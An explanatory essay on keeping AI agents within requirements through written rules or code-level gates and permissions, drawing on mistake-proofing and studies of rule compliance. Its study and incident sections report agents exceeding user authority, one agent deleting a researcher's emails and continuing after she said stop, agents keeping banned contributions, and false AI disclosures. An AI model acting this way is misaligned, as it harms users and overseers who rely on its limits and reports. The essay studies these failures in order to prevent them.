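# Written rules or structural mechanisms: how to control errors by AI agents

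## Rules and mechanisms: the distinction and where it comes from

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. People who deploy one usually have requirements for what must or must not happen, whatever the task. There are two broad ways to secure a requirement: write it down as a rule for the model to read and follow, or build it into the agent's tools, permissions or environment as a mechanism, so that it holds whether or not the model complies. Factory engineers, product designers and hospital managers faced the same choice with human workers before AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

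An airline might let a customer-service agent look up, change and cancel bookings, but forbid it to cancel non-refundable ones. The cancellation tool does not check this rule and cancels any booking that exists. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) uses a simulated airline of this kind from τ²-bench, a public test suite for agents. The model reads the policy in a document, but the tools are permissive, meaning that they carry out any well-formed call, even a forbidden one. A forbidden cancellation therefore goes through without an error, and the agent may report that it has completed the task. The airline cannot rely on error messages to detect such silent violations.

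### From the model's text to a cancelled booking

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes it instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. To act, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. In this case, the request names the cancellation tool and gives a booking number. The harness runs the matching function against the airline's database and adds the result to the model's next input. The cycle repeats until the model writes a closing answer.

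The harness can refuse the model's request before the database changes, regardless of how the model arrived at the request or what the customer said to prompt it.

### Five ways to protect a non-refundable booking

The easiest way to stop an airline's AI agent from cancelling non-refundable bookings is to add a sentence to its instructions forbidding it. The model receives that sentence at the start of every conversation, along with the rest of the airline's policy. The sentence takes a minute to write, and it can include reasons and exceptions that would be awkward to program.

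The airline can also remind the agent at the moment of action. When the agent opens a booking, the harness adds a line to the result telling it to check the fare class before cancelling. Norman (2013) writes in *The Design of Everyday Things* that a reminder that comes too early or too late is as useless as none. He was writing about human memory, so whether better timing helps a model would have to be measured. The reminder is still a rule, because nothing stops the model from disregarding it.

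In a third arrangement, the harness shows a second model the policy and the proposed cancellation call, and runs the call only if the second model approves. This is a mechanism by the definition above, because it doesn't depend on the first model's compliance. But the requirement now depends on how the second model reads a written policy, and Reddy and colleagues point out that such a judge is one more stochastic model call. In return, the second model can judge things that no database field holds, such as whether a customer's letter describes a bereavement.

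A gate does without the second model. It is a fixed check in code that allows or rejects a proposed action before it runs. Reddy and colleagues define theirs as a function of three inputs:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

For the airline, the gate takes the booking number from the call, looks up the fare class and rejects the call if the fare is non-refundable. The gate itself doesn't change the database. If it rejects the call, the harness skips the cancellation and gives the agent a structured reason instead of the usual result, so that the agent can plan again.

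Finally, the airline can give the agent a tool that cannot cancel such bookings. In the mildest version, the gate's check moves inside the cancellation function, which returns an error and leaves the booking unchanged. The retail shop in the same test suite has tools of this type. In a stricter version, the agent can only choose from a list of refundable bookings. In the strictest version, the agent has no cancellation tool, and customers have to go to a clerk.

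Along this range, from instruction to removed capability, the requirement depends less on what a model does with a piece of text, but the airline loses flexibility. If it wants to make an exception for a passenger's widow, it can simply tell an agent that has only a written rule, but it must have the software changed if the agent lacks the tool.

### Why a check in code gives the same answer, and why that may be the wrong one

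A language model writes by assigning a probability to every candidate for the next piece of text and then picking one. An instruction shifts these probabilities, often strongly towards compliance, but so does everything else in the context: the customer's phrasing, the length of the conversation, the other instructions. No separate step compares the output with the instruction and discards what conflicts with it. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the model always pick the most probable candidate, but this removes only the deliberate randomness. Reddy and colleagues ran their main tests at temperature zero and still allowed for variation between runs. The input also varies, because customers word their messages differently.

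Small failure rates add up over many requests. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent breaks the rule in one of every hundred requests for a forbidden cancellation. If the requests are independent, the chance that it handles 300 of them without a violation is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

The gate has no such rate, because it always returns the same verdict for the same call and booking record. A customer's lie about the booking does not change the verdict, because the gate reads the record and not the conversation.

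A gate that gives the same answer every time can still be wrong. If the airline's policy lets passengers with insurance cancel a non-refundable fare, a gate that checks only the fare class will refuse all of them. The cancellation gate that Reddy and colleagues built had to check the fare, timing, insurance and whether the passenger had already flown part of the trip. Their baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals. A model's errors tend to be scattered across customers, whereas a faulty gate makes the same error for everyone in the same position until somebody corrects it. The gate's fault is easier to find, though, because anyone who knows the policy can go through the code line by line and rerun a disputed case.

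The gate can also break. Reddy and colleagues designed theirs to fail open, so if the check crashes, the harness records the error and lets the call through. They did this to keep bugs in the gates from blocking legitimate work. As a result, the guarantee against forbidden cancellations holds only while the gate is running properly.

### Preventing an error, detecting it, undoing it

The airline could block the mistaken cancellation, let it happen and catch it, or let it happen and make it easy to reverse. Manufacturing engineers distinguished these options decades ago under the name mistake-proofing, or *poka-yoke* in Japanese.

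Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer at Toyota, formalised the idea. Grout and Downs retell one of his early examples in *A Brief Tutorial*. A worker assembling a device with two push buttons must put a spring under each, but sometimes forgets one. The usual remedy had been to tell people to be more careful. Shingo instead had the worker count two springs into a small dish before starting. If a spring is left in the dish at the end, the worker can see at once that one is missing from the device and fix it. The worker can still forget a spring, which Shingo called an error, but the dish keeps that error from becoming a defect, meaning a faulty product that leaves the bench.

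Grout and Downs also describe a device at General Motors that acts earlier. A machine welded nuts onto metal panels, and when the feed jammed, it ran without a nut. Sometimes nobody noticed until the car was assembled. The engineers ran an insulated wire through the electrode so that it touched only the nut. Without a nut, no current flows and the machine doesn't run. Shingo used the term "source inspection" for checking the conditions before an operation rather than its result afterwards, and he considered it the ideal. He advised checking results where nobody yet understood the process well enough to check the conditions beforehand.

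Like the wire in the electrode, the airline's gate tests a condition and holds the operation until the condition is met. The equivalent of the dish would be a list, at the end of each shift, of every booking the agent cancelled and its fare class. The list helps only if a person reads it and acts on it, and Shingo acknowledged that his own methods depended on people in the same way.

Making an error reversible is a separate strategy. *What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, the opening chapter of a handbook on errors in health care, includes it under preventing the influence of mistakes. One technique is the "undo" command. Another is decoupling, which separates the error-prone act from the moment it becomes irreversible, as when a computer moves deleted files to a recycling bin. The airline's cancellation tool could do this by marking a booking "to be cancelled at midnight" and holding the seat until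 then. According to the chapter, effortless correction can often be nearly as good as not making the error. But correction at the airline would take some effort, because somebody has to notice the wrong cancellation before midnight. A silent violation gives no sign, so the delay would help little without the list.

The same chapter generally prefers prevention to detection. Within each kind, it ranks devices that force the correct action first, followed by those that shut the process down, then warnings, then sensory cues. It ranks them this way because the stronger devices demand the least attention and discretion from the user. A warning to an agent is text, so its effect is again probabilistic.

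Proponents of mistake-proofing acknowledge that it works better on slips, where someone intends the right action but does something else, than on mistakes in the narrower sense, where the intention itself is wrong. This is because the designer has to know the right action well in advance. The airline knows before any customer calls that a non-refundable booking should stand, but it doesn't know the best new route for a family that has missed its connection.

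### Forcing functions

Norman arrived at similar devices through the design of household and office objects. He calls them "forcing functions", constraints that prevent a person from going on to the next step until they have done the right thing. For example, a car will not start without its key. He distinguishes three types, all of which have counterparts in an agent's harness.

An interlock makes operations happen in the proper order, as when a microwave oven cuts its power when the door opens. Reddy and colleagues included an interlock that blocks changes to any record the agent has not read in the current session. A lock-in keeps an operation going until it is safe to stop, as when a word processor will not close with work unsaved or a harness prevents an agent from ending a conversation with a refund half issued. A lockout keeps people away from something dangerous. Norman's example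 is a gate on the ground floor of a stairwell that stops people fleeing a fire from continuing into the basement. The refusal to cancel a non-refundable booking is also a lockout.

Norman warns that forcing functions can be a nuisance in ordinary use, and that people then disable them. Train drivers and other machine operators have tied down the "dead man's switch", which is supposed to stop the machine when the operator lets go. He thinks the stairwell gate works because it obstructs people enough to make them notice where they are, but not so much that they prop it open. In the airline's case, the person with a motive to disable the check may be the manager who hears from the insured passengers and has the authority to switch off the whole check because of its one bad branch.

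### The hierarchy of controls, and a dispute over it

Occupational safety went further than manufacturing or design and put the options in order. A widely used version comes from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* has five levels, from the most to the least preferred:

1. elimination, which removes the hazard
2. substitution, which replaces it with something safer
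3. engineering controls, which keep the hazard from reaching the worker
4. administrative controls, which change how people work and include training
5. personal protective equipment

The first three rank higher because they need little human action to be effective, while the other two require continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, similarly explains that engineering controls have an advantage because they act on safety directly, without necessarily changing anyone's behaviour.

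In the airline example, elimination means giving the agent no cancellation tool, and substitution might mean giving it a tool that files a request for a clerk to approve. The gate is an engineering control, and the sentence in the instructions belongs with training. Protective equipment has no good counterpart. The comparison is also loose because NIOSH counts limiting access to hazardous areas as an administrative control, whereas in software, withholding a permission can block the agent as effectively as a gate.

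NIOSH also expects engineering controls to cost more at first than administrative ones, but often less to run. A gate can be a few lines of code, which narrows the gap in initial cost, though someone has to keep the code consistent with the policy. Even in factories, the devices were often inexpensive. The publisher's description of Shingo's *Zero Quality Control Source Inspection and the Poka-Yoke System* mentions 112 example devices, most of them under $100.

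Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) question this ranking in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*. They examined 42 safety measures that clinical teams in four British hospitals planned after searching their own procedures for hazards. Two of the researchers independently sorted the measures by NIOSH's levels, agreed on 85.7% of them, and settled the rest by discussion. Thirty-five were administrative. Six were engineering controls, including prescribing software that releases a prescription only after a pharmacist has checked it, and one was a substitution, a standard pump in place of three different devices. The teams had chosen mostly weak measures by the hierarchy's ranking, but Liberati and colleagues ask whether the hierarchy itself might be at fault.

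They object first that the ranking's categories are superficial. "Training" covers both a lecture and an immersive simulation with the whole team, and there is no reason to expect the same effect from both. Second, they object that the ranking leaves out how well a control fits the hazard it is meant for. They cite the safety engineer Fred Manuele's suggestion that when people err because they do not know a procedure, teaching them may do more than changing the equipment. Third, they argue that a control's success depends on factors the ranking omits, such as whether managers support it and respected clinicians adopt it.

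The researchers classified the 42 planned measures but did not assess how much harm each one averted, so the case against the ranking rests on their argument and on other people's studies of training and teamwork. The argument is still good, and most of it applies to agents. "A written rule" is as mixed a category as "training", since it covers both a vague line on page nine and a precise one next to the tool's description. A measure also has to fit the cause of the error. If the agent cancels the wrong bookings because nobody has told it which fare codes are non-refundable, a sentence listing the codes removes the cause. With only a gate, the agent learns the codes by having cancellations refused. The point about managers and clinicians applies only in part, because the people who own the gates have professional standing to protect and respected colleagues to imitate, but an agent has neither.

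Liberati and colleagues still see one use for the hierarchy, as a prompt for ideas. They describe a brainstorming method in which each prompt corresponds to a type of control. The method increased both the number and the variety of options that people came up with. According to *Fall prevention through a systems approach*, trainers for England's National Health Service have since taught the hierarchy to patient safety specialists, 483 of whom completed the course.

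For agents, the reason behind the ranking is sounder than the ranking itself. A control that does not depend on compliance has an advantage over one that does, and the advantage grows as the agent complies less reliably. This supports considering the upper levels first, and asking whether the airline's agent needs to cancel bookings at all before writing a rule about when not to. It does not show that a particular gate is better than a particular written rule. NIOSH orders the levels by "general effectiveness" and grants that administrative controls can work.

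## How often agents break written rules, and how to measure it

An operator choosing between a rule and a mechanism needs to know how often agents break written rules. Most measurements come from coding agents, which write and change software inside a repository, the collection of files that makes up a project. When a coding agent starts, its harness loads an agent context file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which holds the developers' standing instructions. Experiments are fairly easy because a researcher can add a one-sentence rule to this file, let the agent work, and have a program check whether the finished code follows the rule.

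### One rule in four wordings

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, ran such an experiment on 86 programming tasks from ten repositories. They added one rule as the last line of each repository's existing context file. The agent had to put the comment "# @tracked" directly below the first line of every Python function it added or changed. The comment doesn't affect how the code runs. They wrote the rule in four ways: a direct order, the same order with a reason (an audit system uses the marker), a condition beginning with "if", and a prohibition beginning with "never".

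They ran each wording three times on each task with four combinations of harness and model. Claude Opus 5 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in a harness called qwen-code. They counted a session as compliant only if every function the agent had touched had the comment.

| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
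|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Order with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| Condition | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Prohibition | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Even Opus 5 broke the rule in more than a fifth of sessions under the best wording. Sonnet 5's compliance ranged from 17.3% to 71.6% across four wordings of the same rule. The conditional wording did significantly worse than the direct order, with or without a reason, for every model except Qwen3-Coder-Next, which almost never complied. Adding a reason to the order raised compliance for gpt-oss-120b, lowered it for Sonnet 5 and made no difference for Opus 5. The prohibition did significantly worse than either form of the order for Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b, but the difference for Opus 5 could be due to chance.

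These figures are specific to an artificial rule. Tsuchida and colleagues also wrote only one sentence for each wording, so a difference between wordings might come from the sentence's length or vocabulary. The open-weight models ran only in qwen-code, so it is unclear whether the models or the harness caused their low scores. The all-or-nothing count is also strict. An agent that marks each function correctly 95% of the time, independently, would get all the functions right in only 77% (0.95⁵) of sessions with five functions. So a score of 78% for Opus 5 does not mean that it overlooks the rule at one function in five.

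### The file around the rule

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) had earlier used almost the same marker and scored each function separately. The study covered 1,650 Claude Code sessions on TypeScript projects, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. McMillan varied the length of the context file from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule from the top to the bottom, and split the instructions over several files. Some sessions also included a second file with an instruction not to put such comments inside functions.

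None of this had a detectable effect on compliance, which stayed between 60% and 68%. A Bayesian analysis gave positive evidence that length and contradiction had no effect. For position and the number of files, the data could only rule out differences above roughly six percentage points. Some real context files run to thousands of lines, far beyond the range McMillan tested.

The task mattered much more. Agents marked 84.4% of functions when building a button and 45.1% when reworking an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall within a session: the odds of compliance (the ratio of functions marked to functions missed) dropped by 5.6% on average with each further function the agent wrote. In sessions with any omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and the agent still marked 55% of the functions after it. McMillan noticed this decline during the analysis and had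 not set out to test for it. It also varied by task, from a steep decline on one to no overall trend on another. Still, an operator who tests a rule only on short jobs will probably overestimate how often agents follow it on longer ones.

Context files also cost money. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories with developer-written context files. Each agent did the tasks with the developers' file, with a model-generated file, and with no file. The agents also did 300 tasks from SWE-bench, an established coding test, with and without generated files. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the new tasks, and developer-written files raised it by up to 19%. Neither kind significantly changed the share of tasks solved compared with no file. The share was 2.4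 percentage points higher with developer-written files, which could be chance, but these files did significantly better than generated ones.

The extra cost came partly from agents following the context files. They ran more tests, searched more files and used the recommended tools. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents follow context files well. Their conclusion is compatible with the omissions in the marker experiments, because they counted how often agents took up a recommendation, not how often agents failed to follow a rule when it applied. A recommended tool also helps with the job, unlike an audit comment.

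Evidence on how context files affect running time and token use is mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work that measured both in OpenAI's Codex agents and reported gains in efficiency. Developers can check the effect of their own file by removing it for a few dozen tasks and comparing time and token use.

### Many rules at once

Real operators rarely have just one rule. In *OctoBench*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 217 coding tasks with an average of 33 yes-or-no checks each on whether the agent followed a given instruction. The instructions came from the system prompt (the standing text that the harness puts before the conversation), the user's request, the project's files, the tool descriptions and other sources. They tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since replaced by newer models.

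The models passed 80% to 86% of the checks on average, but in the same runs they passed every check on only 10% to 28% of tasks. A customer who needs all the rules to hold will experience the lower success rate, even if a vendor advertises the higher one.

The gap would be wider if failures were independent. An agent that passes each of 33 checks with probability 0.86 would then pass all of them less than 1% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 passed them all 28% of the time, so its failures must be concentrated in some tasks. This matters for the calculations about repetition below, which assume independence.

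### Rules that tell the agent to stop

Some rules require only a little extra work, such as adding a marker comment, while others require the agent to abandon its task. Open-source projects have adopted both kinds after receiving large numbers of AI-written contributions. Some projects ban AI contributions. Others require contributors to disclose AI assistance, run certain checks before submitting, or leave a step to a human. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, collected 106 reported software problems from 49 projects with such rules and asked four agents to fix them.

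In the first condition, the researchers left each project unchanged. In the second, they copied the relevant rule word for word into the context file that the harness loads at the start. In the third, when a run had broken the rule, they sent the agent one message that named the clause and asked for a correction. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance among the four agents.

| What the rule asks | Project as found | Rule copied into the context file | After one correction |
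|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to contribute | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose AI assistance | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | not estimated | 0–33% |

Agents usually added a missing check or disclosure when told to, but they rarely withdrew a finished contribution. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases where it was told that the project bans AI contributions. It also ran the required checks unprompted more often than any other agent. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model that is better at finishing tasks is also harder to stop, and that training may never have rewarded stopping. Four agents are too few to establish a trend, and the figures for leaving a step to a human rest on only nine or ten runs per agent. Still, the difference between adding work and abandoning it is large enough to take seriously,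 because many of the rules that operators care about most require the agent to give up a task. For example, the airline's rule against cancelling non-refundable bookings requires the agent to refuse a customer's request.

Often nobody has written the prohibition down, and the agent has to infer it from what the user asked for. Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities studied such cases in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026). They started from 44 documented incidents in which an agent did more than its user authorised, and expanded them into 286 tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the fix but also posts a reply, including sensitive code, from the user's account. The test environment permits such actions by design, and every task can be completed without them.

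In 6,864 runs of four models in three harnesses, each at two settings of reasoning effort, agents exceeded their authority 19.2% of the time. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. The overall rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%). Whether the action would cause direct harm also made little difference. The results show that current agents often overstep when nothing in their tools prevents it. They don't provide an estimate of how often agents break clearly written rules in everyday use, because the boundary was often implicit and the tasks put pressure on the agent to cross it.

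### Four ways a written rule fails

**The rule is missing from the model's input.** A model can only take in a limited amount of text at a time. When a session approaches the limit, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary. This step, known as compaction, can leave out an instruction.

This may be what happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but to wait for her approval before acting. It archived and deleted hundreds of messages and continued when she told it to stop, so she ran to the computer and shut down its processes. In posts reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she explains that the same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox,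 but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction.

Afterwards the agent wrote that it remembered the rule and had violated it. This is poor evidence against Yue's explanation, because her question had just restated the rule, and a model might well answer yes even if the original instruction was no longer in its context. Another possible cause is a leftover instruction to "be proactive". According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted all such instructions she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that text in the agent's permanent memory file survives compaction, whereas she had given her instruction in the chat.

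A rule can also be missing because the agent never opened the file that contains it. In the runs where Yang and colleagues left the projects unchanged and the harness did not load the rule automatically, the agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 cases. In 242 of the 248 violations, the agent had not seen the policy. Supplying the text did not always help, since three of the four agents still never refused when the ban was copied into the context file.

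**Other instructions can override the rule.** Ding and colleagues built 32 further tasks, each with one deliberate contradiction between instructions. When the user's request contradicted the project's documentation, the models followed the user in 67% to 96% of cases. When the system prompt contradicted the documentation, they followed the system prompt in 61% to 94%. When the user's request contradicted the system prompt, the models differed in which they followed. A rule in a project file is therefore likely to be overridden when it conflicts with either one, which fits the failure of the bans on AI contributions, where the user has asked for what the project forbids. McMillan found no such effect from a contradictory instruction, but in that study both instructions came from project files.

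Text can lead an agent to break a rule without openly contradicting it. Some of the tasks Zhang and colleagues used contained malicious text that ordered a forbidden action or misrepresented what the user had authorised, while others contained only ordinary pressures from daily use. Agents exceeded their authority in 17.6% of runs under malicious pressure and 23.5% under ordinary pressure, so an operator who tests only against attackers would miss the conditions in which violations were more common.

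**The agent does not recognise that the rule applies.** A conditional rule requires the agent to notice that its next action meets the condition. Tsuchida and colleagues give this as the reason their "if" wording did badly. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the direct order also covers only functions that the agent adds or changes, so it contains the same condition in different words. The explanation is more convincing for rules whose conditions are hard to spot. For example, the airline's agent may have the policy on partly flown tickets in its instructions but not realise that it applies to a customer who mentions in passing that she is writing from her stopover.

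**The agent is wrong about the facts.** Some agents in the study by Yang and colleagues followed the disclosure rule by adding a false disclosure. Runs with GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, neither of which comes from Anthropic, attributed the work to Claude. Even after a correction, GPT-5.3-Codex reached only 55% on disclosure, because it often named the wrong company. The researchers do not show why, but a simple explanation is that nothing in the agent's input told it which model it was, so it produced a familiar name. If so, stating the right name would help where a sterner rule would not. The researchers recommend that the harness fill in the name, since it has this information.

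An operator can separate these causes by reading the exact text that the harness sent to the model just before the violation. If the rule is missing from that text, rewording it won't help. Otherwise, the operator can look for a competing instruction or a false statement about the case, then rerun the case with only that changed. The agent's own explanation of why it broke the rule can't replace this check, as the exchange with Yue illustrates.

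### Measuring the failure rate

The airline should divide the number of violations by the number of times customers asked for a forbidden cancellation, not by the number of conversations. If such requests occur in 1% of conversations, an agent that grants every one of them will still look 99% compliant when violations are counted per conversation.

The operator also needs a comparison without the rule, because an agent may already do what the rule requires. In the study by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92% of runs whether or not they copied the rule into its context file. In the marker experiment, however, no model wrote the comment without the instruction in its context file, so McMillan could attribute all the compliance to the instruction.

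The violations then have to be detected. For the airline, a program can easily do this by comparing the bookings before and after each test conversation. Where a requirement needs interpretation, researchers usually have another model read the record and decide, but these judges disagree. Ding and colleagues used three judges. One agent followed every instruction on 10.7% of tasks according to the strictest judge and 15.1% according to the most lenient. An operator who relies on a model judge should check a sample of its verdicts by hand, including some where it found nothing wrong.

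With a rate per occasion, the operator can work out the risk over any number of them. If an agent breaks a rule with probability p each time, and the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one breach in n occasions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent follows a rule 99.9% of the time, the probability p of a breach on each occasion is 0.001. Over 1,000 occasions, the chance of no breaches is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%.

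| Compliance per occasion | At least one breach in 10 | in 100 | in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The results of Ding and colleagues suggest that breaches tend to bunch in practice. Bunching makes a clean record more likely than the formula gives, but the expected number of breaches is still p times n, so records that do contain breaches contain more of them on average. For example, one customer's unusual phrasing might lead an agent to make three forbidden cancellations in a row.

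Researchers who care about consistency therefore report pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task on all of k separate attempts, averaged over tasks. It can't be calculated from the average success rate alone. For example, an agent that always succeeds at half its tasks and succeeds half the time at the others has an average success rate of 75%. Cubing that gives 42%, but the agent's pass^3 is the average of 100% and 12.5%, or about 56%. An operator would also want to know which tasks fail.

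### What a clean test can prove

Suppose that the airline tests its agent on 300 forbidden cancellations and sees no breach. The true rate could still be above zero, because an agent that fails once in a thousand times will usually get through 300 trials unharmed. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set the probability of a clean result to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the airline can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of 300 clean trials would have been less than 5%.

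To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the airline needs about 30,000 trials without a breach. If one breach occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the airline needs about 47,000 trials. Gloaguen and colleagues paid an average of $1.30 per coding task with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a developer-written context file. At that price, testing one rule on one version of the model with 30,000 trials would cost $39,000.

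Published counts of zero need the same caution. Yang and colleagues point out that their 0 refusals in 30 runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 11.6%. The rule of three gives 10% because it uses a slightly less strict convention for the 5% chance of error. McMillan reports that agents without the instruction wrote the marker in 0 of 524 functions, and gives an upper bound of 0.73%. But the functions came from only 50 sessions, and those within a session are not independent. Counting sessions instead gives a bound nearer 6%.

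The trials must also resemble the real work, because no formula can correct for a mismatch. Yue ran her agent on a small inbox for weeks without trouble, but no number of those runs could have shown her the effect of compaction, which only the large inbox triggered. For the same reason, a test result no longer applies when the model changes. At the same settings, McMillan measured 67.7% compliance with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54.9% with Claude Opus 4.6, then the more capable of the two. Sonnet's compliance fell to 56.7% on a different project.

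Identifying a bad rule takes far fewer trials than certifying a good one. An agent that fails 22% of the time, as Opus 5 did with the best wording of the marker rule, has less than a 1% chance of passing 20 trials in a row. An operator can start with 20 trials on long, realistic tasks, and consider running 30,000 only if the agent passes them all and the requirement is serious enough to need that many.

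### Cheap changes to a rule

If agents often break a rule, its author can try a few easy changes before building a structural mechanism. The best supported is putting the rule where the harness always loads it. Copying the disclosure rule into the context file raised compliance from 17% to 60% for GPT-5.3-Codex, from 40% to 76% for GPT-5.5 and from 37% to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not improve. A general reminder to comply with the project's AI policy helped less. A permanent file is also safer than a chat message for a rule that must last through a long session.

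Writing the rule as a direct order, without "if" or "never", takes little effort, and the results of Tsuchida and colleagues support this, although they tested only one sentence of each type. Whether to add a reason for the rule depends on the model. The best wording for one model can be mediocre for another, so a team that uses several models should test the sentence on each.

The largest gains came from telling the agent afterwards which rule it had broken. One such message brought compliance with the verification rules to between 90% and 100%, but it did little for the rules that told the agent to withdraw its work. In a similar experiment, Ding and colleagues fed failed checks back to four models as explicit constraints, and the share of fully compliant tasks rose by 7 to 17 percentage points. But someone has to detect the violation first, and the message comes too late if the agent cannot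 undo the action.

Several popular remedies have less evidence to support them. Shortening a context file from 500 lines to 25 did not improve compliance, and neither did moving the rule to the top. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out model-generated files and anything the project's documentation already covers, but their reason is cost. McMillan suggests having the harness repeat the rule during long sessions, which would make sense because compliance declines within a session, but did not test this. Among the agents that Zhang and colleagues studied, those that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for the rest. That is a correlation, and agents may ask more often when the boundary is easy to see. An experiment that instructs half the agents to ask would be worth running.

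## Which requirements a mechanism can enforce

If agents still break a rule too often after its author rewords it, the operator can ask whether a mechanism could enforce the requirement instead. A mechanism can enforce it if a program can decide whether an action complies at the moment the agent proposes it. The program may use only the action itself and any state it can read, such as database records, files and logs of earlier actions.

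A mechanism can enforce the airline's ban on cancelling non-refundable bookings, because the fare class is in the database. It can't enforce "Be generous to bereaved passengers", because nobody has defined "generous". "Waive the fee if our office promised to" is clear enough, but a mechanism can't enforce it if the office makes its promises by phone without recording them. Nor can it enforce "Every passenger whose flight we cancel must eventually get a refund", even though the database holds all the facts, because a program can never tell that the refund will not come.

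### What developers write in their context files

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the agent context files of 64 popular code repositories, mostly recent AI-agent projects, as they stood on 23 May 2026. They split the files into 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 (64%) were requirements, meaning they demanded, forbade or set conditions on something the agent does. The rest described the project, as in "The backend uses Express with TypeScript."

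They then sorted the requirements by what a check would have to inspect, putting each into the first category that fitted.

| What a check would have to inspect | Share of the 1,361 requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, communication or style, which leave nothing for a program to test | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of files | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
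| One command, file access or network connection | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| The order of several events, or where data came from | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

So 83% of the requirements, or 1,127, concern something a program can observe, but most of them lack details that a program would need. Only 26.4% of the 1,127 name their commands and file paths outright, which is about 22% of all requirements. Another 64.2% refer to something particular to the project, such as "the full test suite", without giving the command that runs it. The remaining 9.4% depend on the task, for example on whether the user has approved a change.

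The 22% understates what mechanisms can do, because anyone who knows the project can look up the test command once and write it into a check. An AI agent can often do this too. Zheng and colleagues had an agent translate all 607 requirements in the table's last two rows into rules for ActPlane, their system for checking an agent's actions inside the operating system. Every translation compiled, at about three cents each. Compiling doesn't show that a rule is correct, though, and in a separate trial some translated rules were too narrow or too broad. Requirements that depend on the task are harder to enforce, because the fact the check needs changes with every session and somebody has to record it where the check can read it.

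Language models also did most of the labelling. One set of agents extracted and labelled the statements, a script confirmed that the extracts matched the files word for word and left nothing out, and separate Claude and Codex agents cross-checked the results. Human annotators then reviewed 100 statements and confirmed their labels. If they found no errors, the rule of three puts the true error rate below roughly 3%. But approving a label is easier than choosing one, and Zheng and colleagues do not report how often two people working separately would have agreed. Some requirements are also hard to categorise. Zheng and colleagues mention "please write comments for each function" as a requirement that no program could check, but a program can easily check whether a function has a comment, though not whether the comment is any good. The shares are best treated as rough estimates, and a hospital's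 or an airline's requirements might divide differently.

### Seven real rules

Zheng and colleagues quote the seven rules below as representative of what they found. For each rule, the test shows what someone has to supply before a check can work.

For the rule "Always explain your reasoning before changes," a program could confirm that the agent wrote some text before editing a file, but not that the text explained anything. This requirement has to remain a written rule unless the operator is willing to let a second model judge the explanation.

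A linter, a program that searches source code for fixed patterns, can fully enforce the rule "Prefer const over let." Both JavaScript keywords create variables, but a variable created with "const" cannot be reassigned later. The linter can flag every "let" variable that the code never reassigns.

A check can enforce the rule "Never push to main directly." "Main" is the branch that holds the project's official version, and a push uploads changes to it. The check needs only the push command and the name of the branch. If the command doesn't name a branch, the check can look up which branch the agent is on.

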